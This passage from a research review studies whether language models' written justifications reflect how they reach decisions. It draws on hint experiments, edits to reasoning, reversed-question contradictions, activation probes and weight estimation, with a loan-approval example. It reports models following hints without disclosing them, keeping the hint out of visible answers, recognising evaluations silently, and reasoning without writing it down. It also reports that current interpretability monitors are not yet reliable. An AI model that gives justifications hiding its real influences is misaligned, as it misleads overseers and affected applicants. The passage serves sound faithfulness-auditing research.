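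Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, by rewarding it for answers that their program accepted. Its success rate rose from 20% to 53% on 1,440 new problems, and from 6% to 38% on levels more complex than any in its training. The gains were much larger on tasks of changing a theory (24% to 80%) than on writing and analysis (16% to 27%), which are the skills a translator needs. Skill at adjusting a theory until it gives the desired result is, if anything, dangerous in a translator, who is supposed to represent the argument faithfully. The training also did little to improve reasoning in ordinary language, and the model's accuracy on one test of reasoning about priorities fell by 6 points.

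In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, all written in ordinary English. The patterns included the Nixon diamond and the rule that penguins are an exception to "birds fly". A typical question was whether "adults have driving licences" and "Mary doesn't have a driving licence" together support the defeasible conclusion that Mary isn't an adult. Several of the best models did very well when they answered immediately. But among models that scored above 75% that way, asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11 points on average, though the effect varied widely (standard deviation 16 points). Perhaps the models thought of exceptions as they reasoned and rejected inferences that are reasonable but not certain.

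These results date from 2025, and newer models have beaten at least some of the older scores. On BoardgameQA, a benchmark of conflicting rules whose sources have stated priorities, Qwen3.5 4B scored 93% before it was trained on ArgGYM. Longer reasoning also usually helped on ArgGYM, where it raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 61% to 82%. The drop Kirkpatrick and Sterken found may remain, though, because ArgGYM's rules are explicit and theirs were everyday generalisations. Deveci and colleagues did not test Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, so the best current score on ArgGYM may be higher than 82%.

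Several systems leave the calculation to a program. In LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang and colleagues, a language model extracts the relevant material and reasons with it, and an ASPIC+ component resolves the conflicts. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates a problem into answer set programming, a language suited to rules with exceptions. A solver runs the program and returns any errors, and the model tries again. On average, this raised scores by 52% relative to the models' unaided scores, mostly because of the corrections. But a solver can only detect a program that fails to run or gives no sensible output, and both theories of the loan paragraph would run without errors.

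Parts of a justification can also be lost because the solver can't process them. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to translate legal and medical guidelines into facts, defaults and exceptions, and then discards whatever doesn't compile. If the default about the payment fault were discarded, the rest of the theory would still run, but approval would no longer follow. Nananukul and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and also give the model a graph of the original rules. Someone checking a justification should have the program list everything it discards.

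### Mistakes that change the argument

A translator can unintentionally improve a bad argument. Ryu and colleagues compared their system with an earlier one, which revises each reconstruction until a solver confirms that the premises entail the conclusion and a language model judges that it matches the text. The earlier system's reconstructions were all valid, but it often turned arguments that only made their conclusions likely into strict deductions. It won only 21% of the comparisons that weren't ties when a language model judged which system had stayed closer to the original argument. Ryu and colleagues call this closeness "faithfulness", by which they mean how well a reconstruction matches the text, not how well the text matches the process that produced the answer.

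Their own system looks for fallacies first, so that it doesn't repair a bad argument. Loan decisions need the same precaution. If a model excuses two years of missed payments because of a one-afternoon fault, a helpful translator might add that the fault had lasting effects on the applicant's account. The reconstructed theory would then support approval and hide the weakness the auditor was looking for.

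*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) makes such repairs by design. It turns language models' explanations into Dung's graphs and, when new evidence undermines the conclusion, finds the least change that makes the conclusion acceptable again. This is useful for keeping an explanation up to date. For an auditor, however, the changes measure how much the original explanation lacked, and she shouldn't attribute the repaired version to the model.

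Invented premises are harder to rule out, because every translator has to add something. The default from steady income to approval is an addition, but the model's mention of income would be pointless without it. "The applicant will keep her job" is also an addition, and the model's paragraph makes sense without it. An analyst can label each item as stated, needed to make sense of the text, or added for some other reason, and then check whether the conclusion depends on anything with the last label.

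Ryu and colleagues' system deletes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses. It would delete the premise about six years in the same job from the loan paragraph, because the analyst supplied no default for it. This is harmless if the analyst only wants to check whether the reasons support approval. But the model may have mentioned the job because it influenced the decision, so anyone testing faithfulness should keep a record of the premise.

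The third common mistake is to rank the reasons when the justification doesn't. An analyst who sees reasons on both sides and a decision to approve may write that income outranks missed payments. The fault then has no effect in the theory, which implies that the bank should approve anyone with a steady income and missed payments, whatever caused them. The model's justification doesn't commit it to that. If the text neither ranks the reasons nor resolves the conflict another way, the analyst should leave the defaults unranked, as in the Nixon diamond, and label any priority inferred from the decision as an inference.

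Asking another language model to review the translation catches some errors but introduces others. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, inserted defects such as missing fields and circular support into argument graphs that people had drawn for 112 short texts. Gemini 3.7 Flash found between 93% and 100% of each kind of defect in all of three attempts. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and it changed its verdict on 6% of them when given the same input again. It objected to 14% of graphs that contained exceptions, compared with 6% of those that didn't, and in some cases it mistook a premise that blocks an argument, as the payment fault does, for one that supports it.

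Bąba and Chudziak recommend checking the graph's structure with an ordinary program, which takes about a millisecond, then running a solver, and using language models only for the remaining checks, such as whether the graph matches the text. The solver would flag, but not reject, a graph whose main claim is defeated or undecided. This matters in an audit because a graph with a defeated conclusion may be the correct translation of a bad justification. Their experiment used one model and small graphs, and they have not yet built the solver stage.

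A program can't determine whether "but" means that the fault cancels the missed payments or weakens them. The best safeguard is to have two people or two different models translate the text independently, without seeing the test results. The analyst should compare what their theories imply for several applicants, since two theories can look different but agree on every case, or disagree only on a case like the applicant without a steady income. If the translators disagree, the text may be ambiguous or one of them may have misread it, and rereading it will often show which. Agreement between two runs of the same model is weaker evidence, because both may misread exceptions in the same way.

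The analyst can also put each theory into plain English and ask the model that wrote the justification which one it meant, if either. A model may agree with whatever the question suggests, so she should present the readings together, vary their order and ask several times in separate conversations. If the model consistently chooses cancellation, she can treat that as what the justification claims, but she still has to test whether the claim is true of the decision. If the model's choice varies, the justification may never have had a definite meaning on this point, and she should keep both theories.

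## Experiments on whether written reasoning reflects how the answer was reached

After working out what a justification claims, an analyst still has to find out whether it accurately describes how the decision was made. Researchers have tested this since 2023. Most of their experiments use chains of thought and multiple-choice questions, because changes in a multiple-choice answer are easy to detect.

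### Planted hints

In a hint experiment, researchers add a hint to a question to push the model towards a particular answer. If the model then gives that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the design to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern or the attribution. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

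Young extended this to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 exam questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. Others put the answer in metadata-like tags, described what an automatic grader expected, or presented the answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth added no text but moved the wrong answer to the top of the list.

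A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five worded hints produced 10,276 such cases, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. By this measure, 69.7% did overall, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

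In Young's experiment, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for acknowledging hints, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Percentages from different hint experiments are therefore hard to compare. Young also ran each version of a question only once, and adding almost any text can change a model's answer, so some models that didn't mention a hint may not have been influenced by it.

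Reasoning models seem to mention hints more often than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared three reasoning models with seven models that lack reasoning training. The seven rarely mentioned the hint. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, but the size of the difference varied greatly with the kind of hint.

Where the model mentions the hint also matters. Many reasoning models write a long private text before the answer that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the private reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its private texts and in none of its 819 answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because words like "source" and "evaluation"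 can occur in reasoning that ignores the hint, and the search would miss paraphrases. Still, a gap this wide matters to a bank, because the justification a loan officer reads is usually the visible answer.

### Changes to the written reasoning

Hint experiments can reveal what the written reasoning leaves out, but not whether the answer depends on what it includes. To test that, researchers alter the chain of thought and have the model answer from the altered version. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the chain off after each sentence, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole chain with dots.

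Suppose a model writes about the applicant's income, then the missed payments, then the payment fault, and recommends approval. If we cut the reasoning off before it mentions the fault and the model now recommends refusal, the missing sentence affected the recommendation. If it still recommends approval, the sentence wasn't necessary, but the fault itself may have been, because the application still mentions it and the model can take it into account without writing about it.

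Lanham and colleagues found that the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Answers could depend heavily on the reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except algebra.

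Replacing the reasoning with dots tested whether writing it out helps because a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. The dots brought no improvement. Rewording the reasoning tested whether the choice of words carries information that human readers miss, and the reworded version worked about as well as the original. Both results suggest that the content of the reasoning mattered for this model. Larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could more often answer without it.

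In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a finer version of the test to 16 newer models. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning to see whether the answer changed, which measures how often a step is necessary. They also gave the model each sentence alone to see whether it reached the same answer, which measures how often a step is sufficient. The table gives results for four of the models on judging whether film reviews are positive and on solving school maths problems.

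| Model | Reviews: steps necessary | Reviews: steps sufficient | Maths: steps necessary | Maths: steps sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call o4-mini's reasoning genuine and GPT-5.4's reasoning about reviews decorative. They describe Kimi-K2.5's reasoning in maths as scaffolding, because writing it out raised the model's accuracy from 2% to 96%, although hardly any single sentence made a difference.

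"Decorative" is too strong a word for the reasoning steps about the film reviews. One review called a film "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote several steps about it, each of which pointed to a negative verdict. In Horty's logic, these would be triggered defaults with the same conclusion. Removing one leaves the verdict in place, but each is still a good reason for it. We would expect steps to be sufficient but not necessary if a model ignores its reasoning, and also if it has more reasons than it needs.

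Cases with reasons on both sides are more informative. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews that contained either a single cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Conflicting cues raised the share of steps whose removal changed the answer from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Removing a step still left the answer unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The hard loan applications also have reasons on both sides, so tests on one-sided questions probably understate how much a model's reasoning matters in those applications.

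When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but the share of necessary steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A bank that demands fuller justifications may get longer ones that are no more closely related to the decision.

An answer can also stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measured confidence. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it, and compared the margin by which the model preferred the correct answer to the best wrong one. If *m* is the margin with the original chain and *m*′ the margin with the corrupted one, the score is

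100 × (*m* − *m*′) / |*m*|.

A score of 50 means the corruption halved the margin. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of a set of logic puzzles correctly but scored −52.5. It became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning contained an error, so it evidently had another way of reaching the answer.

Corrupting a step generally did the most damage 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, and later steps had little influence. Ye and colleagues conclude that models have largely determined their answer by then. If the same is true of loan justifications, the closing sentences, where a model typically writes that one consideration outweighs another, are the least reliable evidence of how it reached its decision.

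### Contradictions without planted hints

A model might behave differently with ordinary questions than with artificial hints or edited reasoning. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river.

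Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the question about the river in 198 of 200 attempts. In one attempt, its reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. By that reasoning, it should have answered yes to the question about the salt flat, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In default logic, this makes the difference in continents an excluder, a reason to disregard the comparison of latitudes. The places are on different continents in both questions, so the same excluder should have applied to the river.

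Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors followed that lean. Among the 15 leading models, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason briefly, had two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). For the eight models with the lowest rates, they sampled many more responses, and an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria.

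They suspect that the form of the question tilts the model towards an answer, and that the model then finds an argument for it. They acknowledge that the wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that the model may then reach its answer by reasoning from those facts. If it recalls one release date for a film when asked about that film first and another when asked about it second, its written reasoning could be an accurate report both times. This explanation is less plausible for the river example, because the model recalled the same locations but changed the standard.

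Passing this test, like having a consistent record of loan decisions, proves little. Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model can give consistent answers for reasons that do not appear in its written reasoning.

They also found what they call illogical shortcuts in answers to hard maths problems. A model guesses a step and presents the result as proved, but calls the same step illogical when asked about it in a separate conversation. The guess makes the argument less cogent, and presenting it as a proof makes the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reached the result.

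### Evidence from inside the model

Some researchers look for the decision in a model's activations. Cox and colleagues could predict most answers from the activations before any reasoning appeared. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present before the written reasoning began. However, information can be present without having any effect. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the depth of nested brackets from Gemma's activations. The classifier was right 82% of the time, but Gemma itself got none of the bracket problems right when it wrote out its reasoning.

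A more direct method is causal mediation analysis, which separates the influence that passes through the written reasoning from the influence that bypasses it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, combined inputs and chains from different runs. Let *p*(*input*, *chain*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. The two effects of the hint are

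- direct effect = *p*(hint, original chain) − *p*(no hint, original chain)
- indirect effect = *p*(no hint, chain written with the hint) − *p*(no hint, original chain).

An auditor could do the same with an applicant's religion by deleting it from the application but keeping the reasoning that the model wrote after reading the original application. If the model still recommends refusal, the religion had its effect through the reasoning.

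Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models with the professor hint, using chains that didn't mention it. The indirect effect, meaning the hint's influence through the reasoning, was above zero for every model and every set of questions, but its size relative to the direct effect varied. Most of the influence bypassed the reasoning when metadata gave the answer away, but passed through it when the hint was a black square beside the suggested answer. They infer that reasoning which doesn't mention the hint isn't purely an afterthought.

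That is correct, but it doesn't make the reasoning a full account of the decision. A hint can influence the answer by leading the model to make up a case for it in the chain of thought. Similarly, a loan applicant's religion might lead a model to write more harshly about her debts, and that harsh paragraph might then lead it to refuse the loan. Under McCain's definition of basing, the debts could be the basis of the refusal because they cause it directly, while the religion causes it only indirectly. The bank still needs to know about the religion, because the applicant would have got the loan if it had not influenced the model.

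A changed answer may also be due partly to side effects of the intervention. One method trains a model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. The retrained model has different parameters from the one under investigation, although the method limits other changes. Another method replaces the reasoning with dots, which creates text unlike anything in the training data. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is why accuracy fell slightly on two of their tasks.

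Tools that only read activations avoid this problem, but their output depends on their design. The Jacobian lens averages over many positions in text to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups the activations, mostly ignores groups that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words.

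Other tools translate activations into sentences. In work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers used one such tool to detect that models recognised an evaluation without writing that they did. The tool also helped automated auditors find what had gone wrong in a deliberately misaligned model.

Such methods become more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning in its chain of thought. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but as of December 2026 its interpretability team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

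### The dispute over measurement

Researchers disagree about how much these results show, partly because small choices in scoring have large effects. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The first used the judge model, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and gave an overall rate of 69.7%. The second accepted any chain with certain phrases, such as a professor having said something, and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The gap was far wider for the first two hints in the table.

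| Hint | Judge model | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| unauthorised answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, probably because models nearly always mention the professor but often present their answer as the result of independent reasoning. Whether that counts as faithful depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

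Automatic judges also make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but few of the chains mentioned the hint, so a judge could score well by nearly always answering that they didn't. Only 36% of the chains that their judge marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it found only 31% of those that did. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests using only chains in which the words of the hint never appeared, and their conclusions held.

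They mainly object to the design of hint experiments. A chain of thought compresses a complicated computation into a short text, so it has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate. They took chains that failed the hint test and used other methods to check whether the reasoning affected the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in up to 60% of cases. In at least half of the cases where the forgetting method applied, forgetting some step changed the model's answer.

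Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention the hint more often given more opportunities. They sampled many chains of thought that ended in the hinted answer and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached about 90% for Gemma-3-4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for two other small models. With the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose.

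This is weak evidence that the omissions were due to lack of space. If a model had an independent 14% chance of mentioning the hint in each chain, it would have about a 91% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the flat results for the other hints show a difference in kind, since the model seems unable to report their influence at all. They may be right, but an applicant receives only one justification, which may omit the influence even if another attempt would mention it.

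The objection to treating every omission as a failure is still sound. If a justification omits the applicant's religion but correctly describes how the model treats missed payments, an auditor can use that description and still object to the omission. She should report the accurate description and the omission separately.

Different tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints in Young's experiment, at 84.9%. In Basu and Chakraborty's experiment, only 0.3% of its reasoning steps were necessary when it judged film reviews, and 10.9% in maths. The different tasks may account for part of the contrast, but the tests also measure different things. A model can mention a hint in reasoning that it doesn't need to reach its answer. Basu and Chakraborty explain their results by proposing that reinforcement learning on reasoning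 tasks makes steps matter. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this explanation well, because few of its steps were necessary even though Young lists it as trained with reinforcement learning.

Finally, tests that depend on misleading a model produce less evidence as models become harder to mislead. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list influenced Young's models in only 186 of 5,976 runs, too few to support many conclusions about any one model. Susceptibility doesn't simply fall as accuracy rises, since Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5 were about equally accurate but followed hints 44.6% and 20.2% of the time. But when a model ignores a hint, that hint can't be used to test whether the model reports its influences. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two contradictory pairs show that it seldom contradicts itself on these questions, but they provide very little evidence about its reasoning on the rest.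 A model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation than when it is advising a bank.

### Comparison with the logic of reasons

These experiments and Horty's logic both concern stated reasons, but they differ in what researchers ask and in what they count as a failure.

| | Experiments on written reasoning | Logic of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Question | whether a hint or a step affected the answer, and whether the text mentions the hint | what the stated reasons support, and what they would support if the facts were different |
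| Unit examined | a hint, a sentence or a whole chain of thought | a default, as part of a theory |
| Relations between reasons | rarely recorded beyond whether a step is necessary or sufficient | support, rebutting, undercutting and priority |
| Failure | an influence that the text omits, a step with no effect, or contradictory answers | a conclusion that the stated reasons don't support, or reasons that support no answer at all |

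Sentences in a chain of thought do not match reasons one to one. The sentence "The missed payments outweigh the income" contains two facts and a priority, so deleting it removes all three. A model may also mention the missed payments in four sentences, so that deleting any one of them leaves the reason in place. The share of necessary sentences is therefore a poor measure of how much any particular reason matters.

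The experiments record least about the relations between reasons. A model passes a hint experiment if the payment fault changes its answer and it mentions the fault. It passes whether it writes that the fault cancels the missed payments, makes them less serious or counts in the applicant's favour. These claims can have different consequences for other applicants, as the two reconstructed theories showed.

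Each approach also finds failures that the other misses. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) divides unfaithful reasoning into arguments constructed for a predetermined answer and chains whose steps don't connect to the question or the answer. It puts gaps and contradictions in the second group, and an analyst can often detect these from a reconstructed theory without running the model again. But if the applicant's religion mattered and the text doesn't mention it, the analyst can find that out only by changing the application and rerunning the model.

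Young's judge model, which assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, comes closest to recording the role of a factor. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours answer B, that the professor's opinion carries no weight here, and that B is right on other grounds. A keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement. Translated into Horty's logic, the justification excludes the professor's opinion as a reason, which implies that the model would have chosen B without it. If the same model reliably chose C when the question didn't mention the professor, the justification is false about the professor's influence.

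## Adding reasons together and measuring their weights

Many justifications give several reasons for the same conclusion and imply that together they are enough. Suppose a model writes that an applicant's steady income and her six years in the same job together outweigh her missed payments. Let a weight be a number for how strongly a factor favors one decision over another, and suppose the income and the job each have a weight of 2 and the missed payments have a weight of 3. If weights add, approval wins by 4 to 3. But Horty's logic only ranks default rules and compares them one at a time. In that logic, the missed payments outrank both the income and the job, so the bank should refuse.

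In philosophy, accrual is the combination of several reasons for the same conclusion into a joint reason. Nair and Horty consider it the strongest argument that reasons have weights and not just priorities. In their example, Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at a bad time of year. He wouldn't go just to see his aunt Olive or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both.

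A joint reason can also be weaker than its parts. Dancy compares reasons that combine this way to rats that are supposedly on the same side but turn and fight each other. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but on a hot day the rain cools you down, so the two together may be no reason to stay at home. In Nair and Horty's medical example, one symptom suggests a disease that a certain drug treats, and another suggests a different disease that the same drug treats. Both symptoms together suggest a third disease, for which the drug is unsuitable. Each symptom alone is a reason to give the drug, but the pair is not.

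### Joint reasons and numbers

One reply is to treat the combination as a reason of its own. The analyst adds a default from "steady income and six years in the same job" to approval, and ranks it above the default from missed payments. In the runner's case, the analyst adds a default from "hot and raining" that excludes the two separate defaults against running. Horty's logic allows this without changes. The reason model of precedent also ranks sets of factors, but in that model adding a factor never weakens a reason, so it can't represent the runner's case.

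Nair and Horty find it implausible that seeing both aunts is a reason unconnected to the reasons for seeing each of them. If there is a connection, someone has to explain which reasons combine and how the strength of the combination depends on the parts. As of 2014, they knew of no successful explanation.

Joint reasons also give the analyst too much freedom. Ten factors that favour approval yield 1,013 combinations of two or more, and she could make almost any single decision look justified by giving the right combination a suitable priority. She should therefore add a joint reason only if the text claims that the factors work together.

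The other reply, developed in Graff's *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), is to use numbers. Its numeric default logic keeps Horty's idea that reasons are the premises of defaults but assigns numbers to both propositions and defaults, so that several reasons can add up. The numbers can also represent reasons about other reasons. Because the logic resembles a neural network, Graff sketches how a program could learn the defaults' values by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks. Graff doesn't think this gives AI systems reasons, and argues that it is misleading to explain their outputs in terms of motivating reasons. As with Keshet's objection, one can accept this and still measure how a system's decisions depend on the facts.

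*A Logic of Weighted Reasons for Explainable Inference in AI* (Pandžić and Graff, 2024) adds weights to justification logic, which had no way to compare reasons in Pandžić's earlier version. The first of its two methods works out which default reasons a reasoner can accept together and takes the values from that result. The second applies all the available reasons at once and pools those for and against each claim. Many pooling rules are possible, and *A Principle-based Analysis for Numerical Balancing* (2024) compares several classes of them by the principles they satisfy.

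Unlike priorities, numerical weights have the drawback of making every reason comparable with every other. Nair and Horty contrast Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French and staying at home to care for his mother, with someone who has promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening. Numerical weights can represent both cases only as ties, but a small extra reason should break a tie. If one twin's house is slightly nearer, that could settle where to have dinner, whereas a slightly shorter journey to join the Free French would not settle the student's problem.

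This objection is about what people should do, so it is weaker when the numbers only describe what a model does. Even when the reasons are incomparable, a model will choose each option some share of the time, and a tester can measure that share.

### Estimating weights from decided cases

A program can estimate unknown weights from decisions. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) does this for machine ethics, the field that tries to design systems to act in ethically acceptable ways. In the paper's model, every reason has a default weight that other facts can change. An amplifier raises the weight, an attenuator lowers it, and an undercutter reduces it to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* makes the same distinction between reasons, which matter directly, and factors that matter only because they affect the weights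 of reasons.

In their example, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is looking at it. She stole a toy from another child earlier that day, which counts against rewarding her. Then your mother releases you from the promise, and you remember that your niece sincerely regrets the theft.

| Reason | Option | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| you promised to eat the cake | eat it | 2 | 0 |
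| you would enjoy it | eat it | 2 | 2 |
| your niece is hungry | give it | 3 | 3 |
| she would enjoy it | give it | 2 | 2 |
| she stole a toy | give it | −3 | −1 |

With the default weights, eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. The release undercuts the promise, and the regret, an attenuator with a weight of 2, reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Giving the cake away then wins by 4 to 2. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that Horty's ordering has no natural way to add up reasons like this.

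A genetic algorithm estimates the weights. It starts with ten candidate sets of weights and scores each by how many known cases it decides correctly. It then mixes the better sets, changes some weights at random, and repeats the process for 100 rounds. In a test on artificial data, a large network of considerations with random weights decided 500 cases with five options each. The algorithm learned from 200 of these cases, without access to the weights, and had to decide the other 300.

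The model was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations and well over 80% with 100. Errors in the training cases hardly changed its accuracy, which stayed above 90% even when each case had a 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced with a random one. Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that the weights did not explain all of this accuracy, so they gave every consideration the same weight. The model still decided between 62% and 73% of the cases correctly, depending on the formula for combining weights. Much of the accuracy therefore came from information about which facts were reasons, which options they favoured and which facts modified them.

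An auditor could use the same method on a language model by fitting the weights to the model's decisions and taking the structure from the reconstructed theory. She should then compare the result with that of equal weights, as Alcaraz and colleagues did, because the weights may contribute little to a good fit. She should also expect lower accuracy than theirs, because their algorithm was given the true structure, whereas she would have to get it from her reading of a text.

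Different weights can also produce the same decisions. If the income and the job each had a weight of 5 and the missed payments had a weight of 6, the missed payments would still outweigh either one alone but not both together. A yes or no shows only which side was heavier. Language models provide more information because their answers vary between runs. If a model approves one applicant in 55% of runs and another in 95%, the tester can estimate how much heavier the case for approval was for the second.

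### Weights from repeated choices

The standard method for this is logistic regression. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two drugs, A and B, whose attributes are each low, medium or high. Let *p* be the probability that it chooses A, and let *d* be the number of levels by which A is better than B on an attribute, from −2 to 2. The regression finds the weights β that best fit the choices in

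ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄.

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which is zero when both options are equally likely. β₀ represents any tendency to choose A regardless of the attributes. Each product β*d* is one attribute's contribution to the choice. The following weights are invented, and β₀ is set to 0.

| Attribute | Weight | A compared with B | Contribution |
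|---|---|---|---|
| efficacy | 1.2 | 1 level better | +1.2 |
| safety | 0.9 | 1 level worse | −0.9 |
| durability | 0.5 | 1 level worse | −0.5 |
| adherence | 0.4 | equal | 0 |

The contributions add up to −0.2, so the model chooses A about 45% of the time and B about 55%. This is a case of accrual, because efficacy is the strongest single reason and favours A, but safety and durability together outweigh it. If the drugs were equally durable, the model would choose A about 57% of the time.

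Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used this regression to check whether models can name the attribute that mattered most. They generated 400 pairs of options for fitting the weights and 100 for testing them. Each option had four attributes and was better than the other option on at least one. They presented the pairs as drugs, public policies or software, with a goal such as the best five-year outcome for patients. Every pair appeared in four versions, with the attributes and options in different orders, and each model answered each version three times. The model had to reply with only its choice and the single most important attribute, such as "A. Safety."

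The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each run at two reasoning settings, one with little or no reasoning and one with more. Freedman and Toni fitted separate weights for each setting and each theme.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test pairs. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that just counted the attributes on which each option was better predicted 63.4%. The models' choices therefore depended on the attributes in a fairly stable way, and some attributes mattered more than others.

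The models were less good at naming the decisive attribute, which Freedman and Toni define as the one that contributes most to the option the regression predicts. They named it correctly in 61.0% of cases. The rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software with little reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with more reasoning. More reasoning raised the rate in every theme for three of the model families. The rate fell for Ministral, but its two reasoning settings were separately trained versions of the model.

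The 61.0% match rate understates the accuracy of the models' reports. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its decisive attribute favours that option, while the model will normally name an attribute that favours the option it chose. The two attributes then can't match, even if the model's report is accurate. Among the 80.4% of choices that the regression predicted correctly, the match rate could be as high as 76%.

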